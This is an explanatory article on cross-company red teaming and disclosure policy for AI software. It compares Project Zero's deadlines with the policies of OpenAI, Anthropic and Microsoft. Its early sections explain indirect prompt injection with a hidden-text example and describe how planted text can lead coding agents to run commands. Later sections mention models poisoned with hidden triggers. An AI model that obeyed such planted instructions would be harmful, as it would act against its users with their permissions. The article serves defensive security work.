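# Norms for cross-company red teaming of AI software

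## How companies test each other's AI software and report what they find

Cross-company red teaming means attacking another company's product to find its security flaws and report them. "Red team" is an old military term for the side that plays the enemy in an exercise, and security engineers use it for people who attack a system so that its owner can repair it. In AI, many of the targets are the programs around the models, such as the coding agents that developers install on their own machines and trust with their files and passwords. Google, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI all look for flaws in software they did not write. They compete with one another and depend on one another's products. No common set of rules covers this work, and the published policies of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI differ on when a finder may go public and how much say the software's owner has.

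### The layers of AI tooling

AI tooling is the software around an AI model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate an output for each input. It cannot open a file or send a message. Other programs, mainly AI agents, do that. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and carries them out through tools. The agent runs on several more layers of software, which rarely have the same owner.

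| Layer | What it does | Who typically owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns input into output | An AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Agent program | Passes the user's request to the model and carries out the actions the model picks | An AI developer (Codex, Claude Code) or a separate software firm (Cursor) |
| Framework | Supplies ready-made code for building agents or running models | Often an open-source project, sometimes with a company behind it (TensorFlow, from Google) |
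| Connector or protocol | Links an agent to outside tools and data | Whoever wrote the connector; a company or standards group for the protocol |
| Model server | Loads the weights and answers requests from many users | An open-source project (vLLM) or a chip maker |
| Hardware driver | Lets the other software use the chip | The chip maker |

The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic first published for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. A single request to a coding agent can pass through all six layers, so someone who finds a flaw often has to start by working out whose software contains it.

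NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should almost never be assigned to a model. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website. Similarly, a model that responds to hostile input is still doing its ordinary calculation, and the repair belongs in the software that let the input in or acted on the output. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training so that it misbehaves on a hidden trigger. NVIDIA releases both models and frameworks, so it has a stake in where CVEs are assigned, but there is a practical reason for its position, since a framework's owner can patch a specific fault but nobody can patch a tendency that all language models share.

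### How a piece of text becomes a security flaw

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page of soup recipes. The page's owner has added white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "marmalade". The user cannot see this text, but the agent reads it and ends the summary with "marmalade". The model receives the request and the page together as text, and it has no dependable way to tell which instructions have the user's authority. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker does not interact with the agent directly. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's input box.

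The harm a manipulated AI agent can do depends on what actions it can take. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) describes the danger as a sequence in which untrusted input enters a system, something an attacker can manipulate (here the model) processes it, and the result goes to a tool that acts on it. A chatbot without tools can mislead its reader, but a coding agent can run commands with its user's permissions. A stranger who controls a web page, a bug report or a comment in a code file may therefore be able to run commands on a computer where they have no account. In ordinary software security, this is called remote code execution, and it is among the most serious outcomes a flaw can have.

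Removing the command tool does not always help. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of tests up to July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out that an agent that can only write files may write to a settings file that another program later executes. Neither telling the model to refuse risky actions nor asking a second model to vet each command helped much. Developers' agents often install software packages, so a request to install one looks routine, but the installation can run any code the package's author included. The team recommends limits enforced outside the model, such as an isolated environment without open internet access.

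Lynch and Harang add that most "AI" vulnerabilities do damage only when combined with an ordinary vulnerability. A report about an agent therefore tends to involve both a model's tendency to follow planted text, which no vendor knows how to remove completely, and a tool or permission that the vendor could change. Vendors and finders can disagree about which of the two the report describes.

### Who does the testing

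The oldest of the main teams is Project Zero, which Google formed in 2014 to study zero-days (flaws that attackers know about and for which the vendor has no patch) in widely used hardware and software. Its decision to search other vendors' products as well as Google's own drew early criticism, according to Communications of the ACM. Google's *A summer of security* describes Big Sleep as an AI agent that Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed to search software for unknown flaws. NVIDIA's AI Red Team assesses many kinds of AI systems. Its *AI Red Team* page includes an October 2025 post on exploiting AI developer tools, among which NVIDIA counts Cursor, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works on using the company's Claude models to find flaws in other people's code, mostly open-source code. OpenAI's security researchers report flaws in third-party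 software under the credit "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". Aardvark is the company's flaw-finding agent.

Much of this work concerns software unrelated to AI. Anthropic's published findings include flaws in ClamAV, a virus scanner from Cisco, and in Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. The companies did not write separate rules for AI products, so the same policies cover a virus scanner and a rival's coding agent.

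The process is simpler when a company attacks its own product, because the company can order the repair itself and doesn't have to warn an outsider privately. At least some of the agents in NVIDIA's six months of tests ran on an internal network, which puts that work closer to self-testing. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities instead measure how much harm a model could do, for example how well it can break into software, and they leave no vendor with anything to patch. Once a model can pass such a test, though, using it on real software takes little extra work. Project Naptime, a Google framework for models that hunt for flaws, began as this kind of evaluation, with scores on a benchmark from Meta. It then grew into Big Sleep, and Project Zero (2024) described that agent's first real-world find, a memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed the error on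 the day they received the report.

### The route of a report

The vendor is the company responsible for a product and for fixing it. Open-source projects often have no vendor, only maintainers who look after the code, many of them volunteers. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the people who can fix it before publishing any details. Project Zero uses the term more narrowly, only when the vendor also chooses the publication date.

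A report starts with **discovery**. Researchers read source code, feed a program malformed input until it crashes, or have a model do both. In an early account of its work, Anthropic described putting Claude in a virtual machine with a copy of an open-source project and standard debugging tools. Disputes over permission can arise even at this stage. Anyone may read open-source code, but Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorized to test it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers commercial software, including flaws that staff come across while using it, and does not state this requirement.

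**Validation** comes next, because a suspected flaw may not be real. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every report before it leaves the company. Anthropic pays six security firms to try to reproduce what Claude has found. According to Anthropic, by 2 November 2026 Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. That rate reflects the firms' judgment, and it includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to repair. It also does not cover everything maintainers receive. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered results.

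The finder then **notifies the vendor privately**, usually through a security email address or GitHub's private reporting form. OpenAI's reports typically include the flaw's impact, the affected versions and steps to reproduce it. Project Zero also gives the vendor a disclosure deadline, a set number of days after the report, when it will publish whether or not the vendor agrees. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team began publishing the vendor, the product and the dates within about a week of each report, but nothing about the flaw. If a maintainer does not answer Anthropic, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 30 days at present, and after 15 days for reports from January 2027.

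When a company reports a flaw in a rival's software, it matters who else reads the report. Project Zero (2019) explains that its unpublished reports typically stay within the team, so the rest of Google gets no head start on protecting itself. OpenAI's disclosure team, by contrast, checks whether OpenAI uses the faulty software and, if so, involves the relevant staff. This is a normal precaution, but it can protect OpenAI while the vendor's other customers are still exposed.

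In **triage**, the vendor decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by early November. Disagreements are common at this step. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says a finding can have separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they conflict. The vendor may also answer "won't fix", meaning that the bug exists but is outside what the project undertakes to defend against. Project Zero then publishes the bug, reasoning that a bug the vendor does not treat as a security flaw needs no secrecy. Prompt injection makes these disagreements harder to resolve. OpenAI, for instance, has a security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws, and a separate safety bug bounty for problems that may not meet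 the definition of a vulnerability. It takes reports of text that reliably hijacks a user's agent through the safety program.

**Repair** is slower than discovery. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087, about one in eight. Many of the reports are recent, so this count understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, but it still shows a large backlog. People also disagree about whether a flaw has been fixed. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, describes Project Zero going back and forth with vendors several times to settle this for a single bug, especially when the code runs on the vendor's own servers and outsiders cannot inspect it.

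A repaired flaw may get a **CVE**, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which the non-profit MITRE maintains with US government backing. Companies use these identifiers to check whether they run affected software, but the catalogue is incomplete. Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 of GitHub's equivalent advisories, and some maintainers shipped a fix without announcing anything. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers, so a flaw in a hosted agent can be introduced and fixed without ever being listed.

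The companies' policies differ most on **publication** of the technical details. Project Zero publishes on a fixed day, currently 90 days after the report, even if no fix exists. OpenAI commits to no date and usually waits for the vendor's consent. The choice depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw independently (rediscovery), because secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no figure.

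The last step is **installation**, which neither the finder nor the vendor fully controls. Silvanovich calls the time between when a fix is released and when users install it the patch gap. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the vendor fixed, and language models let them do so almost at once. A vendor can close the gap quickly for a service on its own machines, but users of a coding agent on a laptop or a driver in someone else's data centre may stay exposed long after the vendor considers the flaw fixed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the fix is released because it cannot tell how many people have installed it.

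### Four views on the rules

Project Zero holds that people who find flaws should publish them on a fixed deadline, the same for every vendor. Under OpenAI's policy, the vendor should normally set the publication date, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or neglect. Anthropic's policy emphasizes a third view, that finders should send reports no faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Others would give the work to neutral testers who have no competing product.

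## The case for publishing on a fixed deadline

Project Zero's case for deadlines begins with its researchers' experience of working without them. Before the team existed, they let vendors choose the publication date, and Project Zero (2019) says that after more than a decade the results "weren't particularly compelling". Vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. The researchers also didn't see vendors get better at sorting reports or at writing, testing and shipping patches.

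Slow repairs leave users at risk for longer, usually without their knowledge. Attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that researchers report, and nobody can tell whether they already have a particular one. A deadline makes delay a problem for the vendor too, because a vendor that misses the date has to explain an unrepaired flaw to its customers.

Project Zero also insists on the same deadline for every vendor. If the finder negotiated each deadline separately, every vendor would have a reason to ask for more time. A common deadline also leaves Project Zero, a Google team that reports flaws to Google's competitors, less room to favour a partner or punish a rival.

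As evidence that deadlines work, Project Zero cites two unnamed vendors. One improved its response time by 40% over seven years of reports about the same product, and the other doubled the frequency of its security updates.

### The compliance record

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero's tracker held 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline. The team had published 95 of them before users could get a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% "under deadline". That figure includes fixes made during a grace period, which vendors could request from February 2015 if they expected to finish within 14 days after the deadline. Project Zero added the option after cases such as a monthly patch release scheduled for two days after the deadline.

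| Flaws since 13 February 2015 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Repaired in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published unrepaired | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Subtracting these figures from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which Project Zero published 35 before they were fixed. So vendors fixed about 83% of flaws within 90 days before the grace period was introduced, and 84.5% afterwards. Most of the rise in the headline rate, to 96.9% since 2015, came from the 14-day grace period. Some vendors may have used the extra days only because they were available. The earlier flaws also had deadlines, so these figures don't compare having a deadline with having none.

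Better evidence on whether deadlines affect repair times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and allows 120 days for a repair rather than 90. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Most vendors given 90 days finish within that time. Vendors therefore seem to work to the deadline they are given, although the two programmes report different flaws in different products and nobody has tested this in an experiment.

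The compliance rate has two other limits. It covers only flaws that the tracker lists as "New" or "Fixed", which leaves out those the vendor declined to repair. That omission could be large for AI agents, because vendors often dispute whether planted text exposes a flaw. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so flaws reported by others may have waited longer for a fix.

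Outright exceptions are rare. Project Zero lists ten extended deadlines among 2,103 cases, from only five occasions. Four are for flaws in Exynos phone modems, which the team held back together in 2023 for between 136 and 174 days. Three are for flaws that attackers were already using when the team found them in October 2020. The other three occasions have one entry each, including the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which had several CVEs but are listed as one case, at 216 days. The 238 grace periods don't count as exceptions, because the rules provided for them.

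### Whether publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers

Project Zero says that publishing a small number of flaws that users cannot yet patch has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. It calls this counterintuitive, since publishing such flaws seems to put users in danger.

Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw carries little risk, because a modern attack on a phone or browser usually chains several flaws together and a typical Project Zero report describes only one. An attacker has to find the others and make the whole chain reliable, which takes skill and money. Anyone with enough of both could have built a similar attack from some other flaw. Less capable attackers tend to wait for something easier, such as a finished exploit that leaks. Attackers also have little time to use the flaw, because a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and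 they are more likely to be detected once the details are public. Vendors repair most flaws before the deadline, so the risk arises in only a handful of cases, and Project Zero weighs it against years of faster repairs.

Project Zero made this argument before AI models could build exploits quickly. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws for which vendors have released patches that some users have not installed. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that in the study, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then restricted to selected partners, turned 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits without human help. The first exploit was ready less than an hour after the patch appeared, 18 days before the Firefox release that contained the fix.

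Windows was harder because the model had no source code, but the model still built working exploits for 8 of 21 flaws, all within 18 hours according to SecurityWeek. A company that manages its own Windows machines typically needs seven days to get a patch to 90% of them.

These experiments started from patches. A Project Zero report should help a model more than a patch does, because it describes the flaw in detail and often includes code that triggers it. An attacker also doesn't need a restricted model. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from public information alone. It is no longer true that only experts can turn a published flaw into a working attack.

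Parts of the older argument still hold. The Windows exploits raise the privileges of someone who can already run code on the machine, so each is still only one step in an attack. The public record also does not show real attackers speeding up. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They caution that defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet be using these models at scale, and that they cannot tell which from the records.

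Project Zero's position has changed. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported today is a much greater immediate risk to users than one reported last year, and treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Silvanovich does not repeat the claim that publishing unrepaired flaws is neutral, and accepts that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit. The case for a fixed deadline now depends heavily on how often attackers find the same flaws themselves, because secrecy does little to protect users when they can. If attackers rarely find the same flaw, publishing it unrepaired does more damage in 2026 than it did in 2019.

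The older reassurance was always weak for AI tooling. Project Zero lists design flaws and logic bugs, which need little extra work to exploit, among the things that opportunistic attackers do wait for. Many flaws in coding agents are of this kind. When planted text makes an agent run a command, the demonstration in the report may already be a complete attack that anyone can paste into a web page.

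### From "Full 90" to "90+30"

Most of Project Zero's rule changes have concerned the period after a flaw is repaired. In 2020 it tried a rule called "Full 90", under which it published a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor had repaired it in the first week. The team reasoned that a vendor who wanted users to have time to install a patch would release it sooner. Willis (2021) reports that the rule did not significantly change repair times, and that vendors kept objecting to releasing details before most users had the patch.

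The "90+30" rule of 2021 therefore separated the two periods. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details. In Project Zero's examples, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published that day. A vendor with a grace period had until day 104, but publication then came on day 120 at the latest, so a patch on day 100 left users only 20 days to install it.

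Willis called this a slight step back for rapid publication. Without the technical details, defenders find it harder to check that a patch works, look for related flaws or write rules that detect an attack. Project Zero planned to make up for this by shortening both periods in 2022, probably to 84 and 28 days, because multiples of seven make a deadline less likely to fall on a weekend. It never shortened them, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

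The 2025 trial of early announcements was aimed at a delay that the 90-day deadline could not address. Willis calls it the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier fixing its code and other companies shipping that fix in products built on the code. A fix to a chip driver does not protect a phone's owner until the phone's maker ships it. The same delay can arise between layers of AI tooling. Willis describes an early announcement as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It lets those who depend on a product know that a fix should be coming.

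In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the trial's extra pressure on vendors but expected that announcements that don't state severity could cause needless panic. He added that Google is not neutral, since it gains when people lose confidence in competitors' products.

A year later the assurance about attackers also looked weaker. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. Project Zero's notices reveal less, only the product and the dates, but an attacker with plenty of computing power can still learn from the product's name where to look. Silvanovich did not withdraw the practice when announcing the next policy.

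### The "Full X" rule

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with "Full X", under which it publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero has dropped the grace period and the 30 days for installation. It will still track whether a vendor has repaired a flaw and say so if it has not, but a repair no longer changes the publication date. It made the change partly because, with AI, it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. It wants a rule that both it and the vendors can automate.

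Publication can still come earlier in three cases. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under Google's general policy, which has a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has made the details public, and it will if the vendor asks. Rare postponements, as for Spectre and Meltdown, will also remain possible.

Suppose Project Zero reports that a coding agent runs commands hidden in a file it opens, and the vendor releases a fix 47 days later.

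| Rule | Details appear | Time to install the repair before then |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77 | 30 days |
| Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | 43 days |
| Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days |
| Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30 | None; the repair comes 17 days later |

The first step helps this vendor. Under Full 90, anyone who repairs a flaw before day 60 gets a longer quiet period than before, while slower vendors lose out. A repair on day 83 used to give users 30 days before the details were published and now gives them seven. A repair on day 100, which the grace period once covered, now comes ten days after publication.

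That last case is common. If Full 90 had applied to the 238 flaws that vendors repaired in the grace period, and the vendors had worked no faster, Project Zero would have published 298 of 1,927 flaws before they were repaired. That is 15%, compared with the actual 3%, even without a shorter deadline. The 2019 argument relied on such cases being rare, so the new rule depends on vendors working considerably faster.

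Full 90 failed to speed vendors up in 2020. This time it has no grace period, and it comes with a published schedule of shorter deadlines, which gives vendors a reason to invest before 2028. Project Zero also now places less value on the 30 days of silence it is giving up. If attackers can work out a flaw from the patch almost at once, that silence protects few users, and Silvanovich argues that it can endanger them by creating a false sense of secrecy.

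### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Three days later, Anthropic announced a larger immediate cut. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic gives much the same reasons as Project Zero. It says the old norms were based on people writing repairs at human speed and on nobody else being likely to find the same flaw, and that neither is still true.

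As written, this will be the stricter policy throughout 2027, but Anthropic's deadlines can change. A vendor that is making progress may get another 14 days on request. Flaws under active attack have a seven-day deadline, with a possible seven-day extension. Anthropic will agree a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. If a maintainer never answers, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator but still aims to publish when the normal period ends. The new deadlines do not cover flaws that an AI system has found and no person has reviewed.

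The two companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should determine its deadline. Anthropic gives the worst flaws the shortest deadline and generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't determine the deadline, because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. Project Zero can use a single deadline more easily because it reports only flaws with a substantial, demonstrated impact. Anthropic also reports many less serious flaws, and a single deadline would push maintainers to treat all of its reports as equally urgent.

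Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about how long users should have to install a patch before the full technical details are published. Anthropic has shortened this wait from 45 days to 30, while Project Zero has eliminated it. If a vendor repairs a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would normally publish the full details on day 50, while Project Zero would publish them on day 30 under Full 30.

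The experiments by Xiao and colleagues provide evidence both for and against publishing on a fixed deadline. When a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, withholding the details mostly keeps them from defenders. But Mythos Preview failed on 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so a full description could still have helped an attacker in more than half the cases. That share will presumably shrink as models improve.

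The third difference is negotiation, which Project Zero has tried to remove and Anthropic still relies on. In June 2026, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck criticised the earlier version of Anthropic's policy in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He pointed out that one clause promised to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, while another stated that Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The new policy keeps both clauses but with shorter periods. They are compatible if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to the full technical account, but the policy does not specify this.

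Garrity also counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged it still had unpublished high- and critical-severity reports older than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. So far Anthropic's deadline has worked more as a target than as the fixed date Project Zero has in mind.

Anthropic also reveals less while it waits. For each finding, its public ledger lists a hash, a string computed from the details that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered them. Anthropic adds a severity rating once the maintainer has the report, but does not name the project until the disclosure period ends. Withholding the name avoids pointing attackers at a product, but it also means that companies that depend on the product get no early warning.

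### Vendors' objections to a sudden change

Before it announced Full X, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main concern was that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline would make vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious flaws reported by others, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

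Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts, on a schedule that Silvanovich calls "challenging but realistic". It is unclear whether 30 days is realistic. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix Chrome flaws that outsiders reported. At that pace, it would miss a 30-day deadline more often than not. But the median was 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system, so a well-staffed team may be able to meet the target.

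Some open-source developers also have doubts. GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. It reasoned that most of its maintainers who fix a flaw before the deadline do so in the first 30 days. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one developer hoped that other projects would not copy the change, because several reports can arrive at nearly the same time and GNOME's speed is a poor guide to other projects' speed. GNOME's reasoning also leaves out the maintainers who missed the deadline.

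The phased schedule addresses the first objection better than the one about priorities. Since 2019, Project Zero has answered the priorities objection by arguing that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank all reports by impact. Anthropic's new policy is a step in that direction. But a vendor with more 30-day reports than its engineers can handle will still miss some deadlines, and under Full X it cannot get extra time for the less serious flaws while it fixes the worst.

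## The case for letting the vendor set the date, and the disputes over Project Zero

Vendors who oppose fixed deadlines argue that a finder cannot tell from the flaw alone how long a safe repair takes. The estimate also requires the vendor's knowledge of which versions it still supports, which other programs depend on the faulty code and how its customers use it. Microsoft has made this case in public since 2010, and it was the vendor in most of the well-known disputes with Google's researchers.

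Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) describes the company's preferred practice, in which a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes no details until the vendor has had the chance to offer a fully tested update or a workaround. If attacks have begun, publication can come earlier, ideally as a joint effort that tells users how to protect themselves. Microsoft does not specify how many days the vendor should get. Vendors had previously called this practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible.

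*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), a companion Microsoft post by Katie Moussouris, explains why patches can take a long time. It is usually quick to check that a patch closes a simple hole, but checking that it breaks nothing else can take much longer, depending on how other products use the same code. Moussouris suggests that this work causes many of the disagreements over timing. Even a 1% failure rate could affect millions of Microsoft's customers, some of whom would presumably put off installing the next update, which is itself a security problem.

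Vendors also point out that users bear the risk of early publication. Chris Betz of Microsoft's Security Response Center argued in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that most customers cannot use published details to protect themselves because they depend on the vendor's update. He added that attackers exploit almost no privately reported flaws before a fix is out, but exploit flaws published without a fix far more often.

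Betz gave no figures. A vendor can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and it is easy to miss attackers quietly using a secret flaw. Microsoft had conceded in 2010 that limited attacks might be happening without its knowledge. The claim about published flaws has better support, because attackers made heavy use of a Windows flaw that a Google researcher published that year.

A system without deadlines also depends on finders trusting the vendor. In May 2026 a researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws, including some in Microsoft's antivirus program, and blamed a breakdown in the company's handling of reports, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft replied in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that it had not received the details beforehand, restated the case for coordination, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit. Rapid7 (2026) reports that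 leading figures in the field feared this would make other researchers less willing to work with Microsoft.

### OpenAI's open-ended timeline

OpenAI has a policy close to Microsoft's for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls its stance on timing "intentionally developer-friendly". OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take maintainers longer to fix properly. Project Zero and Anthropic later drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend, because models that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

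OpenAI sets no date but lists six circumstances in which it may publish. The usual one is the vendor's explicit consent. People outside OpenAI can check some of the six much more fully than others.

| When OpenAI may publish | Who decides whether this applies |
|---|---|
| The vendor has given explicit permission | The vendor |
| There is credible evidence of active attacks | OpenAI, though outsiders can often check |
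| Contacting the vendor may be futile, for example because it does not answer | OpenAI, though the vendor can show that it answered |
| The vendor is unlikely to act, or has not acted with "appropriate diligence" | OpenAI |
| Publication is essential to protect the rights, privacy, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users or third parties, or the public interest | OpenAI |
| The law requires publication | Lawmakers and courts |

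These exceptions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. "Appropriate diligence" has no set number of days, so a vendor on day 100 cannot tell whether it is late. OpenAI can also publish if it predicts that the vendor won't act. The clause about protecting property and the public interest is the broadest, because almost any serious flaw threatens somebody's security.

OpenAI also allows itself to publish when timelines shift or when it materially disagrees with the vendor about severity or patching. Such disagreements are common when the flaw is in an AI agent. It may share a report with government bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the whole policy and says that nobody may rely on it, so the vendor can expect OpenAI to ask for consent but cannot veto publication.

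Microsoft's exceptions for flaws in third-party software, as Betz summarised them in 2015, are narrower. They include cases where the details are already public, there is evidence of attacks, or the vendor does not respond. An outsider could check most of these.

The difference matters most between rivals. If OpenAI found similar flaws in two competing coding agents, its policy would allow it to wait a year for one vendor and two months for the other, and the second vendor would have no rule to appeal to. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, but without a deadline there is no compliance record like Project Zero's, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

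### The 2010 Windows disclosure

The first big dispute came four years before Google formed Project Zero. On Saturday 5 June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a Google security engineer, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help program of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Web pages could open help documents through a special kind of link. Windows was supposed to allow only documents on an approved list, but a mistake in that check let a hostile page run commands on a visitor's computer. Ormandy published the details, with a working demonstration, on the evening of 9 June, US time.

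Ormandy and Microsoft gave different accounts of the days before he published. According to Threatpost's *MS Patch Tuesday*, Ormandy spent five days trying to get Microsoft to commit to a fix within 60 days, and published when it would not. Microsoft said it had told him on the Monday that it could not discuss a date until the end of the week. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher*, it complained that it had been given less than four days.

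Ormandy (2010) justified publishing *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly* by arguing that attackers probably already knew this part of Windows well, since researchers had broken it several times before. Ormandy also thought Microsoft would have ignored a report that lacked a working exploit. The post included a workaround and an unofficial patch. The SANS Internet Storm Center relayed Microsoft's warning at the time that both the analysis and the workaround were incomplete. This gives some support to Microsoft's view that a finder sees only part of the problem.

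Microsoft (2010) knew of no attacks on 10 June. The first real ones appeared on 15 June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft admits increase in zero-day XP attacks*, and had reached more than 10,000 PCs by the end of the month. iTnews' *Microsoft urges patching of Support Centre flaw* reports that more than 25,000 computers in over 100 countries and regions had recorded at least one attempt by midnight on 12 July. Securelist's *The figures behind the headache* gives a separate count by the security firm Kaspersky of over 14,000 attacks by early July, and an average of 300 websites hosting the exploit on 2 July.

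Microsoft's numbers show that attackers started using the flaw within a week of its publication. If any had used it before 5 June, nobody reported it. The numbers don't measure how many people lost anything, because they cover only computers running Microsoft's security products, which may have blocked many of the attempts.

Microsoft released the repair on 13 July, 33 days after publication. It had planned to release it in August but moved faster because of the attacks, which was easier because the flaw affected only two versions of Windows. The regular August release was due on the 10th, 66 days after the report, so Microsoft would have come close to the 60 days that Ormandy wanted. Publication brought the repair forward by four weeks, but users were exposed to attacks for the four weeks before it arrived. The case also suggests that engineering alone doesn't determine how long a repair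 takes, since Microsoft worked faster in response to the attacks.

The dispute already included a complaint about Google itself. Ormandy had written that the post represented only his own views, but the blogger mrb counted that Microsoft's two blog posts named Google eight times and never named Ormandy.

In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google then suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. It complained that some vendors used the language of responsibility to delay repairs for years. That September, Google added that the limit was not meant to punish vendors. It thought that after 60 days users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it.

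This rule was more flexible than the one Project Zero later enforced. Google's researchers could set a deadline to suit the difficulty of the repair. For example, Google said a design error needed longer than a simple memory bug. iTnews reported that in 2013 Google added a seven-day limit for critical flaws that attackers were already using.

### Windows and Apple, January 2015

Project Zero started in July 2014 with a 90-day deadline, which its bug tracker enforced. Each report carried a notice, quoted by The Register (2015), that the details would "automatically become visible to the public" if no patch was broadly available by the deadline. At the end of December, the tracker published a Windows 8.1 flaw this way, along with code that demonstrated it. The flaw let someone who could already run programs on a computer gain higher privileges. Microsoft fixed it on 13 January.

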